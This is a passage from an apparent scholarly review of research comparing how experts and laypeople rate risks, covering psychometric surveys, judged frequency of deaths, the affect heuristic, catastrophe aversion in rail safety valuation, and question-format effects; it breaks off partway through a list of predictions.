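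Wright and colleagues also note that the 1979 experts rated 26 of the 30 hazards higher than each lay group did, whereas experts in most later studies gave lower ratings. They suggest that this difference may reflect the experts' lack of detailed knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the response scale was open-ended and the experts used a much wider range of numbers. Someone whose ratings run from 10 to 2,000 will rate most hazards higher than someone whose ratings run from 10 to 300, whatever either believes about the hazards.

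Wright and colleagues concede that the experts seem to have treated the question about "risk" as a request to estimate a magnitude, and that laypeople may have been more likely to treat it as a request to evaluate qualities. This amounts to a difference in how the two groups defined "risk". Wright and colleagues mainly dispute the idea that experts are more accurate.

### Underwriters and students

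Wright, Bolger and Rowe then tested accuracy directly in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (2002). They compared university students with life underwriters, who assess how likely applicants for life insurance are to die. They asked both groups for frequencies and never for "risk", so that nobody could factor in dread or fairness.

For a range of potentially lethal conditions, each respondent estimated the marginal probability (the chance that a person dies of the condition) and the conditional probability (the chance that someone who has the condition dies of it). For rabies in a rich country, the marginal probability is tiny and the conditional probability is close to 1. Respondents also compared conditions in pairs, judging which was deadlier and by what factor.

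The students and underwriters both put the conditions in roughly the right order, and both overestimated the probabilities. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. When comparing pairs of conditions, the underwriters were significantly better at judging how many times deadlier one was than the other, but both groups underestimated the ratios. The underwriters did slightly better on a number of measures.

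This is a fair test of whether experts know more, and the result counts against the assumption that they know much more. It doesn't show that the two groups mean the same thing by "risk", because the researchers deliberately kept that word out of the questions. If anything, the result makes a difference in definition more plausible. If professionals know only a little more than students about what kills people, greater knowledge can't easily explain why experts' risk ratings in 1979 followed deaths so much more closely than laypeople's did. However, the professionals in this test were underwriters, and the 1979 experts may have known more about industrial hazards in particular.

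Wright and colleagues attribute the small margin to how underwriters learn. Supervisors judge trainees by how closely they agree with senior underwriters. An applicant whom the company should have refused may die 20 years into a 25-year policy, too late for the underwriter to learn from the mistake. In an earlier review of expert judgment in many fields, Bolger and Wright counted six studies in which experts performed well and nine in which they performed badly. They argued that experts do well when a task resembles their daily work and gives them usable feedback. American weather forecasters have both, and for some kinds of weather their judgments have beaten the available statistical methods. Experience isn't enough by itself. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but they were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up.

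Rare disasters give experts almost no feedback. Wright and colleagues give mad cow disease in Britain in the early 1990s as one example, when expert predictions about whether people could catch it from beef turned out badly and politicians used them selectively to reassure the public. Thomson and colleagues are less pessimistic about aviation, because committees investigate each accident and send their findings to every unit, and because the chance of an event such as a hydraulic failure stays much the same for years. Experts can learn this way only where accidents happen often enough to investigate. Where they don't, an expert could easily give a low rating because of a mistaken belief about probability, even if the expert defines risk as everyone else does.

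### The oil and gas managers

*Risk Perception in the U.K. Oil and Gas Production Industry* (Wright, Pearman and Yardley, 2000) best supports the view that experts and laypeople give similar ratings. In the study, loss-prevention managers, other managers and students rated seven short descriptions of hazardous events in the industry. The loss-prevention managers, who were the experts, did not rate the events as less risky overall than the others did. The non-experts also did not disagree among themselves noticeably more than the experts did.

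This result is a problem for Sjöberg as well as for Slovic. Preventing such losses was the experts' job, so by Sjöberg's rule they should have rated the events drastically lower. The researchers suspect that earlier studies exaggerated the gap by choosing hazards of great public concern, such as radioactive waste. The format may also have mattered, because the survey described hazardous events as occurring, which leaves respondents less room to disagree about how likely such events are. If experts rate risks in their own field low mostly because they are confident that accidents won't happen, asking about an accident that does happen might not reveal the difference.

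The groups gave equal risk ratings but disagreed about some of the risks' qualities. The loss-prevention managers believed more strongly than the others that the events posed little threat to future generations, that the risks were precisely known, and that people could control them. A layperson who shared those beliefs and counted those qualities as part of risk would have given a lower rating. The managers did not, so either they gave the qualities little weight or something else, perhaps a higher estimate of the damage, raised their ratings. A statistical analysis of what explained each group's ratings was inconclusive. The 1979 results showed the reverse pattern, with experts and laypeople agreeing about the qualities but not the risk. In both cases the experts' ratings seem only loosely related to the qualities, as Slovic and colleagues had claimed.

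### Experts without a common definition

"Experts" vary at least as much as laypeople in what they call risk. Boholm (2019), in *How do Swedish Government agencies define risk?*, searched the agencies' websites and found 14 definitions. Many loosely defined risk as the likelihood of a bad event multiplied by the size of its consequences. The agencies also often used the word in ways that didn't match their own definitions.

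The number 14 overstates the disagreement, because many of these definitions share the same basic formula, probability multiplied by consequences. But the formula doesn't specify which consequences to count. One agency could count deaths, and another could count money or damage to a forest. And if agencies depart from their own published definitions, a survey researcher can't assume that an official who answers a question about risk has the agency's definition in mind.

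Experts in a single industry can also rate its risks differently. *The Differences in Risk Perception between Practitioners in the Non-Coal-Mining Industry* (2022) summarises research on construction in which architects rated risks lowest and engineers highest, with contractors and safety professionals in between. A survey of only architects would therefore find a different "expert view" from a survey of only engineers.

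### Experts who warn and experts who promote

Sjöberg limits his claim about low expert ratings to disputes in which scientific analysis finds a very small risk but many people believe it is large. In other cases, experts see a serious danger that many people ignore. His examples are unhealthy diets and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Experts also rate drinking and smoking as riskier than the public does.

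Experts differ partly because their roles differ. A doctor who studies smoking warns the public about a hazard, while a nuclear-waste engineer promotes a way of dealing with one. The Swedish specialists who called the risk of spent fuel negligible were judging a disposal method that they or their colleagues had developed. If experts' ratings depend on their role, a survey's result depends on which experts the researchers recruit, and no survey can establish how experts in general compare with the public.

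Summaries of Sjöberg's work don't always keep this distinction. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), a page from a European project on culture and disasters, describes expert estimates as more objective, "i.e. lower, in most cases". But a lower estimate isn't necessarily more objective, since an expert who rates the risk of smoking higher than the public does may well be more objective than the public.

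But many of the same examples also fit a simpler explanation, that experts count only deaths. Smoking kills vast numbers of people and stored nuclear waste has killed very few, so experts who counted only deaths would rate smoking high and nuclear waste low whatever their jobs were. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a deadly hazard outside the experts' responsibility, such as radon for nuclear-waste specialists. Many people underestimate radon, so specialists who knew the figures and counted deaths should have rated it higher than the public did, yet Sjöberg found that they rated it about the same. This supports his explanation, although the specialists may not have known how many people radon kills.

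### Later comparisons

Nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, let researchers compare the groups on hazards with no record of deaths. Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, had 375 laypeople and 46 experts rate 20 uses of nanotechnology and three other hazards, including asbestos. Both groups considered asbestos much riskier than any of the nanotechnology uses. The laypeople gave higher ratings than the experts, but dread and trust in government agencies were important predictors of perceived risk in both groups' average ratings.

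This is good support for Sjöberg's claim that experts' ratings are lower than laypeople's but have a similar structure. It is also nearly the opposite of the 1979 finding that experts' ratings were unrelated to dread. However, there are no annual death statistics for a new coating, so even an expert who would otherwise follow them has to rely on other clues, and trust in the agencies that check the product is a sensible one. The dread scores could likewise reflect a belief that the product may turn out to kill people. The groups also looked less alike when Siegrist and colleagues analysed individuals instead of averages. Trust, perceived benefits and general attitudes to technology influenced laypeople's ratings, while confidence in government agencies was an important predictor among the experts.

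Experts in this field are also not always less worried than laypeople, as the title of Nanowerk's *Some nanotechnology risks worry scientists more than the public* (2007) shows.

One way to reduce differences of belief is to give everyone the same facts. In *Risk Prioritization in the Food Domain Using Deliberative and Survey Methods*, Siegrist, Hübner and Hartmann (2018) gave participants (92 laypeople and 14 experts, according to their conference summary) detailed descriptions of 28 hazards related to food and everyday items. Participants ranked the hazards, discussed their group's average ranking, and ranked them again. The two rankings correlated highly, so the discussion changed little. People who have read the same description can still disagree about how far to believe it, but the stable rankings suggest that more discussion of the facts won't quickly bring people together.

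An experiment on skiing goes further, because the researchers controlled the facts and varied them one at a time. In *Expert and lay judgements of danger and recklessness in adventure sports*, Ebert and Durbach (2022) surveyed 362 experienced skiers and 2,080 laypeople about a fictional person planning a ski tour. The descent had killed about 1 in 160,000 skiers in some versions and 1 in 1,600 in others. The researchers also varied whether the person was competent and whether the trip raised money for charity. Respondents rated how dangerous the trip was and how reckless the person was to make it.

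The experienced skiers gave lower ratings overall. Their ratings also depended more than the laypeople's on the death rate and the person's competence, and less on the charity. This counts against the view that the groups judge alike, and the design rules out the explanation that only the skiers knew the death rate. The skiers' attention to competence also fits a concern with deaths, since a beginner is presumably more likely to die than the average skier on the same slope. The effect of the charity is harder to interpret. A good cause can make a trip less reckless without making it less dangerous, so responding to it isn't necessarily a mistake about risk.

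### Whether specialists are the right experts

Defenders of the 1979 finding can reply that most of these studies tested the wrong people. The 15 experts in the 1979 study assessed risk professionally, so they needed a measure for comparing hazards as different as pesticides and mountain climbing, and deaths per year is the obvious choice. Toxicologists, pilots and nuclear engineers know one field well but have no professional reason to make such comparisons. On this argument, surveys of specialists can show that knowing a technology doesn't lead people to define risk as deaths, but not that risk assessors define it some other way.

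The reply also answers Sjöberg's objection that the 15 experts in the 1979 survey were not experts on the individual hazards. The claim was about how people trained to assess risk use the word, and for that purpose broad knowledge matters more than deep knowledge of any one hazard. The reply does not answer the objection that there were only 15 experts. Of the nine studies in Rowe and Wright's review, only the 1979 survey asked general risk assessors about such a wide range of hazards. The underwriters in the 2002 study were also professional risk assessors, but they were not asked what they meant by "risk".

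Accepting the reply greatly narrows the original claim. In a dispute over a reactor or a pesticide, the experts the public hears from are mostly engineers and toxicologists who work in the field, not people who compare risks across fields. If only the second group equates risk with annual deaths, the 1979 survey can't explain why a nuclear engineer rates nuclear power as safe.

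## The view that lay ratings express error or attitude

Some writers doubt that laypeople apply any definition of risk when they rate it, whether the experts' or a broader one of their own. Some of these writers think laypeople misjudge how likely a harm is, or forget what it would cost to avoid, and that researchers then read a coherent definition into the results. Others think a risk rating mostly reflects how much someone likes or dislikes a technology. Ratings of dread and risk would then correlate because people answer both questions from the same feeling.

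### Fears that come before the reasons

Howard Margolis, a social scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Dealing with Risk* (1996) that lay ratings express error. He argued that people's response to a danger depends on what they notice. If they notice only the danger, they want safety almost regardless of the burdens it imposes. If they notice only the burdens of avoiding it, they dismiss the danger. They weigh the two only when they notice both. On this account, a layperson who calls nuclear power involuntary, uncontrollable and dreadful is giving reasons for a fear that came first, so the ratings on psychometric scales result from the fear and don't explain it.

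One of Margolis's examples is the removal of asbestos from New York City's schools in 1993. Experts thought the danger to pupils was tiny, but parents wanted the asbestos gone. Once the work kept schools shut and parents had to look after their children at home, many of them sided with the experts. They had changed their minds about what the city should do, but not necessarily about how dangerous the asbestos was. A parent could think asbestos as risky as before and decide that a closed school was worse. Overlooking the drawbacks of a precaution therefore explains public demands for action better than it explains risk ratings.

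In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's collected papers, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that laypeople sometimes care about things that a death count leaves out, but he thinks many of their disagreements with experts come from factual mistakes. He also describes a failing he calls probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people concentrate on how bad it would be and hardly respond to how unlikely it is.

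Probability neglect is hard to distinguish from a broad definition of risk. Someone who ignores the 1 in 1,000 chance that the dam above the city will burst would give the dam a high rating, and so would someone who knows the figure but counts catastrophic potential as part of risk. Their answers would differ only if they were reminded of the probability. The first person should then lower the rating, but the second would have no error to correct. Comparative surveys rarely include such a reminder.

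### Misjudged causes of death

The best evidence of lay error comes from the same group of psychologists who credited laypeople with a richer concept of risk. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) made 106 pairs from 41 causes of death, ranging from botulism to heart disease. For each pair, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. Strokes killed 85 percent more Americans than all accidents together, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members picked strokes. On average, the students judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly as strokes. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

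Another 70 students estimated the yearly deaths directly. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, as people do in most estimates of this kind. Their answers also depended on the figure they started from. Students who knew that cars killed 50,000 people a year gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than students who knew only that electrocution killed 1,000.

Mistakes about particular causes of death can explain why laypeople rank hazards differently from experts, whereas compression alone can't, because it squeezes the estimates together without changing their order. Strokes killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students who compared pairs of causes put the factor at about 106. The general trend in their answers predicts a factor of 1,002 for two causes that far apart, so compression accounts for an error of about 100-fold, and mistaken beliefs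 about strokes and botulism for a further error of nearly tenfold. The students overestimated dramatic causes such as floods, tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes, asthma and heart disease. They also tended to overestimate causes that kill many people at once. If risk ratings rest partly on beliefs like these, some of their correlation with catastrophic potential could come from mistakes about frequency.

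These errors were far from random. Once Lichtenstein and colleagues had allowed for compression, the students' remaining errors correlated 0.90 with those of the League members. The answers even fitted together arithmetically. On average, students judged accidents 26.3 times as deadly as strokes, and strokes 10.5 times as deadly as emphysema, which implies that accidents are

26.3 × 10.5 ≈ 276

times as deadly as emphysema. When asked about that pair directly, they said 269. The students had a stable, shared scale of deadliness that put accidents and strokes in the wrong order. Slovic and his co-authors later cited the consistency of lay views in their favour, but people who share the same mistakes can be just as consistent.

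News coverage is one likely source of the shared mistakes. Slovic and colleagues report that two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. With the true death rates held constant, people's estimates correlated 0.89 and 0.85 with the number of deaths reported in each newspaper. This fits the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, since editors may also print what readers already worry about.

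Telling people why they make such errors did little to correct them. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed students 19 badly misjudged comparisons and asked them to improve on the earlier answers. Some students first read an explanation of how publicity and vivid memories mislead people. Of these students' new answers, 53.8 percent were closer to the truth, compared with 52.4 percent among students who had read no explanation.

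This shows that laypeople make large mistakes about deaths, but not that those mistakes produce their risk ratings. The researchers in the 1978 study left out causes whose yearly toll fluctuated widely, which excluded most of the rare disasters that experts and laypeople argue about, and nuclear power wasn't on the list. When the later survey included it, laypeople gave it the lowest annual death toll and still rated it the riskiest. An error that explains this rating would have to be about the probability of a disaster, which the 1978 study didn't measure. The case for error is stronger for more ordinary hazards. Bostrom cites a 1981 study by von Winterfeldt and colleagues, who concluded that the probability of death was a primary determinant of intuitive risk judgments, though they found that catastrophic potential mattered too. If laypeople mostly judge risk by deaths, wrong beliefs about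 deaths will lead to wrong ratings.

Experts also make mistakes when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height, and none did. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and made independent errors, the chance of all seven missing would have been less than 1 percent (0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008). A gap between expert and lay ratings can therefore reflect errors by both groups.

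### Ratings as likes and dislikes

Feelings could produce high ratings even among people who have no false beliefs about deaths. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson, 2000) gives evidence for this. People who think a technology is very beneficial tend to rate its risks low, although society has little reason to keep a dangerous technology unless its benefits are large. The researchers told students about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology, such as the benefits of nuclear power. Students who came to think better of the benefits tended to lower their risk ratings too, though they had read nothing new about risks. In another experiment, students who had to answer quickly showed a stronger inverse relationship between their risk and benefit ratings. The researchers concluded that people derive both judgments from an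 overall good or bad feeling about a technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

Slovic helped to develop this idea, although it limits what his own 1979 data can show. If people's answers about dread, lethality and disasters came from the same feeling as their risk ratings, the multiple correlation of 0.95 would mainly show that the feeling stayed the same from one question to the next.

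Two results from those surveys count against explaining lay risk ratings by feelings alone. First, laypeople ranked nuclear power last for yearly deaths, though a general dislike of it should have led them to overestimate its deaths as well as its risk. Feelings might affect answers to vague questions more than answers to numerical ones, but that would make the explanation less general. Second, individuals' ratings of dread and risk had an average correlation of only 0.19, which should have been much higher if both expressed the respondent's own dislike. This result isn't decisive, because the dread scale asked how people in general react.

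Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, argues that cultural values shape these feelings. People who favour equality and collective responsibility readily see danger in industry. People who favour hierarchy and individual freedom tend to play down such dangers, because admitting them would invite restrictions on activities they admire. Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,540 US adults for *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (2012). Respondents who knew more science and handled numbers better weren't more worried about climate change overall, but the gap between the cultural groups was wider among them.

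This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that lay ratings go wrong because people reason poorly about probability. If that claim were right, people who reason better should agree more with one another and with the scientists. Kahan's account also makes it harder to separate attitude from belief. Respondents who let their values decide which evidence to trust end up with different beliefs about the facts, and more evidence may not settle their disagreement. However, climate change is unusually partisan in the United States, so the finding may not extend to hazards such as X-rays or power mowers.

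### Choosing which deaths to prevent

Error, dislike and a broad definition of risk can all explain the same ratings after the fact. Choices between safety programmes distinguish better between these explanations. If laypeople count catastrophic potential as part of risk, and want less risk, they should be willing to give up something to avoid many deaths at once (catastrophe aversion).

In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) define catastrophe aversion as preferring, between two gambles with the same expected number of deaths, the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. Catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference. The US president and vice-president, for example, don't fly together. If every flight has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, a shared plane gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that both die, and separate planes reduce it to 1 in a million. The expected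 number of deaths is 0.002 either way, but separate planes make it almost twice as likely that at least one of them dies. Catastrophe aversion isn't obviously what everyone should want. The economist Thomas Schelling thought a family should fly together, so that nobody survives to mourn the others.

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the psychologists behind the broad lay definition, ran one of the early experiments. Their 1984 paper, *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, challenged the common view that one large accident is more serious than many small ones with the same total toll. According to Rheinberger and Treich, they asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 percent chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have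 cut the expected number of deaths by 10 percent.

The London Underground provided a more realistic setting. After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, the operator wanted to know whether to spend more per life on preventing such disasters than on preventing single deaths. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) found that passengers valued Underground safety more than road safety because of control, voluntariness and responsibility, and that the possibility of large accidents added nothing to this value.

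Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013), in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation*, report that the researchers asked 222 Underground users, in groups of six to eight, whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents. Twenty percent agreed and 67 percent disagreed. Rheinberger and Treich report that the 67 percent thought separate accidents were worse, but people who thought the two equally bad would also have disagreed. A further question, which allowed respondents to answer that the options were equal, asked them to choose between two schemes that would each prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, one by preventing large accidents and the other by preventing small ones. Forty-six percent chose the small-accident scheme, 23 percent chose the large-accident scheme, and 31 percent thought them equally good.

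Respondents who preferred either scheme then said how many small accidents the small-accident scheme would have to prevent for the two to be equally good. The arithmetic mean of the answers put the value of preventing a death in a large accident at 0.98 times the value in a small one. The researchers later decided that a plain average of ratios is misleading. Suppose that half of a group values large-accident deaths at twice the others and half values them at half. The two camps should cancel out, but the mean ratio is

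(2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25,

and it is also 1.25 when the ratio is turned upside down. A better method gives each person's preferred scheme a score of 1 and the other scheme a fraction, and divides one average score by the other. In the invented group this yields 0.75 / 0.75 = 1. In the Underground data it yields 0.79, a clear discount for deaths in large accidents. The same method cuts the value of Underground safety relative to road safety from 1.51 to 1.16, so much of the premium for control and responsibility disappears too.

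The schemes were supposed to save equal numbers of people, but some respondents doubted that money could prevent large accidents, because their causes are so hard to foresee. Someone with that doubt might prefer the small-accident scheme and still think a disaster is worse.

Later rail studies support the same conclusion. In 1998, only 20 percent of 130 respondents thought that the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. After a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, the figure was still only 23 percent in a new sample of 150. In two surveys in 2006, with almost 3,000 respondents in total, the researchers compared the value of preventing many kinds of rail death with that of preventing the death of a responsible adult passenger who dies alone in a train accident. Respondents valued preventing a death in a large collision 1.18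 times as much, and preventing the death of a drunken passenger who falls from a platform 0.33 times as much. The difference for the large collision was small, and Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, report that respondents did not value preventing a death in a multiple-fatality accident significantly more. Respondents considered more than the number of deaths, but who was to blame mattered far more to them than how many people died together.

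### Officials who fear disasters more than the public

In 1994 British Rail assumed that its passengers gave some risks extra weight. It set the value of preventing a death at £2 million, 2.8 times its usual figure, where a risk affected many people who had little or no control over it, or where the risk was already high. Jones-Lee and Spackman explain that the multiplier came from the judgment of people with long experience of such decisions. It allowed for lack of control, dread and blame as well as catastrophic potential, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an accident's size. The rail industry dropped the distinction between the two values in 2003, after surveys had failed to find public support for it.

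Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2012), in *Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions*, compared administrators with the public. In their Swedish survey, both groups imagined they were policymakers and chose between safety projects. The public most often chose to avoid many small accidents rather than one large one. Administrators split almost evenly, with about 40 percent for each option and 20 percent undecided. In an older French study, 22 senior administrators showed strong catastrophe aversion. That sample is tiny, and officials responsible for local safety may have been thinking of the inquiry that follows a disaster.

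In these results, officials if anything gave large accidents more weight than the public did, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between experts who count deaths and laypeople who also count catastrophic potential. However, administrators aren't the risk assessors of 1979, and choosing a policy for others may involve duties that rating a hazard does not.

### How much the choice studies can bear

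Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results on choices about lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. The tally makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because several of the experiments barely involve catastrophes. In one of them, 52 of 53 people chose to divide a scarce serum equally among 100 islanders, leaving each with a 10 percent risk of death, instead of giving a double dose to half of them. The double dose would have left risks of 5 percent for those who got it and 15 percent for the rest. Both plans lead to ten expected deaths. Equal doses count as the more "catastrophic" plan because the variance of the death toll is slightly higher:

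- Equal doses: 100 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 9
- Unequal doses: 50 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 8.75

Nobody would notice that difference. The respondents' views about which plan was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly, so fairness explains those choices much better than an attitude to disasters does.

Wording also has a large effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked people to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble that had the same expected deaths but might let all 600 die. Only 22 percent chose the certain result when it was described as 400 deaths, compared with 72 percent when it was described as 200 lives saved. The options were the same both times, so the same public can seem willing or unwilling to risk a catastrophe depending on how researchers describe the deaths. In a later version that mentioned both the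 deaths and the survivors, 43 percent chose the certain result.

Some apparent acceptance may also come from numbness to large numbers. In Rheinberger's own study of road accidents, the best-fitting formula treated the badness of an accident as its death toll raised to the power 0.84. An accident that killed six people would then count as only

6^0.84 ≈ 4.5

single deaths. Respondents might really believe that each extra death matters less, but few would defend that belief. Others explained that they blamed the authorities for a stream of small accidents and saw rare large ones as bad luck. A preference built on numbness is no better evidence of considered values than a rating built on fear.

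The most relevant exception concerns nuclear power. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) asked people to choose between energy policies that differed in the chance and size of a nuclear disaster, with death tolls between 4,000 and 20,000, and found catastrophe aversion. This study deserves more weight than another study of railways because it covers the same hazard that produced the puzzle in 1979, at nearly the same scale. But respondents paid attention to the number of deaths and not to the probability of a disaster. Their choices might come from a considered dislike of disasters or from the probability neglect that Sunstein describes.

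### Accidents as signals

Defenders of the broad lay definition can answer the railway studies with Slovic's argument that accidents are signals of future trouble. A large accident may frighten people because it suggests that nobody has the technology under control. In his 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic argued that a train wreck may kill many people but disturb society little because everyone understands trains, while a small accident at a reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory may disturb it much more. On that view, London's passengers should be among the people least likely to show catastrophe aversion.

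A small invented example shows how strong such a signal can be. Suppose that a new type of reactor is either well designed, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, or badly designed, with a 1 in 100 chance. People initially think there is a 5 percent chance that the design is bad, so the yearly probability of an accident is

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0006.

If an accident then happens in the first year, the probability that the design is bad rises to

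(0.05 × 0.01) / 0.000595 ≈ 0.84,

and the yearly probability of another accident rises to about 0.0084, 14 times what it was. The calculation contains no death toll, so an accident that kills nobody can be as alarming as one that kills thousands. Railways have such a long record that one more crash hardly changes the estimate.

The design of the studies removes this effect. When a question states that either scheme will prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years, an accident can't reveal that the true danger is greater, and respondents have no reason to wonder whether the worst case is worse than stated. If uncertainty makes reactors frightening, people might calmly accept a stated toll of 300 deaths and still be right to fear a reactor that nobody fully understands.

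The reply justifies the lay reaction to accidents but weakens the original explanation, because people who respond to such signals, as they did after Three Mile Island, may be counting only expected deaths. It's also unclear that uncertainty would make people catastrophe-averse. Rheinberger and Treich point out that when experimenters leave the probability of an unlikely loss vague, people often prefer the vague option to a known risk. Those experiments mostly involve money, and nobody has shown that people have the same preference when the risk comes from a reactor.

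A better defence is that rating a risk and deciding what to do about it are different tasks. A League member could call nuclear power the riskiest item on the list because of what it might do, and still think that a government should save as many lives as it can, whether the deaths would come in one disaster or many small accidents. The choice studies don't show that this person is inconsistent, because their participants never rated a risk. They are stronger evidence against the political argument that Slovic based on the ratings. If officials ought to follow the public's concerns, and most of the public would rather prevent the small accidents, a high rating for catastrophic hazards gives officials little reason to spend more per life on preventing disasters.

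## Whether practitioners' low ratings come from the question asked

Respondents asked how risky something is must usually decide for themselves who is at risk and whether to rate the chance of harm or its size. Practitioners and laypeople might decide differently. If so, the question's vagueness partly explains why practitioners give their own field low risk ratings, and a more precise question would bring the two groups' ratings closer together.

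### Whose risk, and which part of it

Sjöberg (1992), in *Risk perception and credibility of risk communication*, tested how ratings change when a question specifies who is at risk. He gave 395 people different versions of the question, including ones about risks to themselves, to their family and friends, and to Swedes in general. People rated the risks to themselves much lower than the risks to others, with family and friends in between. Because the versions were assigned at random, the difference must come from the wording.

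When a question doesn't say whose risk to rate, a nuclear engineer might think of the staff at a well-run plant and a layperson of the whole country. That alone could produce a gap between their ratings. But Sjöberg also found that people's ratings of the risk to themselves and to others are closer together when they feel they can't control the risk. People rated alcohol a high risk in general but a very small one to themselves, because they believed they could control it. Few people believe they can control the risk from nuclear waste, so it probably matters less there whose risk the question asks about.

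Britt-Marie Drottz-Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist who often worked with Sjöberg, analysed six studies of how non-experts define risk. In five of them, people also rated various adverse events, giving the lowest ratings for the risk to themselves, higher ones for the risk to people in general, and the highest for the threat to society. Most people did not use a logically coherent definition built only from probability and consequences. Among those who did, people who defined risk by its probability gave lower ratings than those who defined it by its consequences. Drottz-Sjöberg (1991) likewise writes in *Risk: How you see it, react and communicate* that people who stress consequences tend to give higher ratings.

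Such differences could produce a gap between practitioners and laypeople, but only a limited one. Suppose that on a seven-point scale, people who define risk by probability give nuclear waste an average of 2, and people who define it by consequences give it a 4. Suppose also that 80 percent of practitioners and 40 percent of laypeople define it by probability. The averages are then

- Practitioners: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4
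- Laypeople: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2

The gap between practitioners' and laypeople's ratings is 0.8 points. Even if every practitioner took "risk" to mean probability and every layperson took it to mean consequences, the gap would be only 2 points. If a survey finds a larger gap than that, the groups must also differ in their beliefs or in how they use the scale.

It also isn't clear that most laypeople rate risks by their consequences. In another of Sjöberg's studies, 157 people rated 43 risks, some potentially fatal and some banal. For each, they judged the size of the risk, the probability of a bad outcome, its severity, and how much they wanted the risk reduced. For risks to people in general, the average rated size of a risk correlated 0.966 with its probability and −0.067 with the severity of its consequences. Demand for risk reduction correlated 0.093 with probability and 0.813 with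 severity. *Consequences of perceived risk* (Sjöberg, 1999) reports the same contrast and a replication among home insurance customers. Respondents rated some trivial risks, such as catching a cold, at least as high as fatal ones, such as getting AIDS.

These people seem to have used "risk" to mean probability. The items may have encouraged this, because "the risk of catching a cold" is an ordinary way to talk about the chance of an event. "The risk of nuclear power" names no event, so a respondent has to pick one before thinking about its probability. The 1979 survey asked about whole activities and technologies, which may be one reason its lay respondents seemed to consider so much more than probability. Sjöberg's correlations come from averages, so they don't show how closely any one person's ratings followed probability.

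If laypeople mean probability by "risk", they must rate nuclear waste high mainly because they think harm is likely. The results also make a practitioner's low rating harder to interpret. A practitioner can call a risk very small because an accident is improbable, and still want expensive precautions because the accident would be terrible.

### The format of the answer

The format of a question can greatly change the answers, even when the question is about a well-defined quantity. The influenza estimates in *Facts vs. Fears* come from an experiment in *Judged Lethality* (Fischhoff and MacGregor, 1983), which asked 158 people how deadly 20 conditions are, using four mathematically equivalent formats. One group estimated deaths per 100,000 sufferers. A second was told the number of sufferers and estimated how many died. A third was told the number of deaths and estimated how many sufferers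 survived. The fourth estimated how many people survive for each one who dies. The table shows typical answers for three conditions, all converted to deaths per 100,000 cases.

| | Diabetes | Car accidents | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths per 100,000 | 487 | 6,195 | 13,011 |
| Estimated deaths, given the number of cases | 101 | 3,272 | 3,666 |
| Estimated survivors for each death | 52 | 31 | 131 |
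| Estimated survivors, given the number of deaths | 5,666 | 6,813 | 27,477 |
| Public health statistics | 800 | 2,500 | 16,250 |

People's answers in one format implied that about one heart attack in four is fatal, while their answers in another implied one in 760. Yet they ranked the 20 conditions similarly in every format, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. Repeating the experiment with ten of the conditions gave the same pattern. Fischhoff and MacGregor concluded that laypeople have a fairly stable sense of which conditions are deadlier, but that the size of their estimates depends greatly on how researchers ask.

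In a comparative survey, both groups answer in the same format, so the format produces a gap only if it affects one group more than the other. It easily could. Imagine cardiologists who know the true figure for heart attacks and can convert it correctly into any format. Compared with them, laypeople who estimated survivors for each death would seem to understate the danger by a factor of

16,250 / 131 ≈ 124.

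Laypeople who were given the number of heart attack deaths and estimated the number of survivors would seem to overstate how deadly heart attacks are by about 70 percent. Depending on the question, a researcher could therefore find the public far too calm or somewhat too alarmed, even though people's knowledge of heart attacks was the same.

### What the wording explanation predicts

The 1979 account suggests a more specific reason for practitioners' low ratings, which is that they count only expected deaths when a question says "risk". If this explains the gap, it should have three consequences:

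- The gap should shrink when a question names the quantity it is about, because nobody then has to interpret the word "risk".
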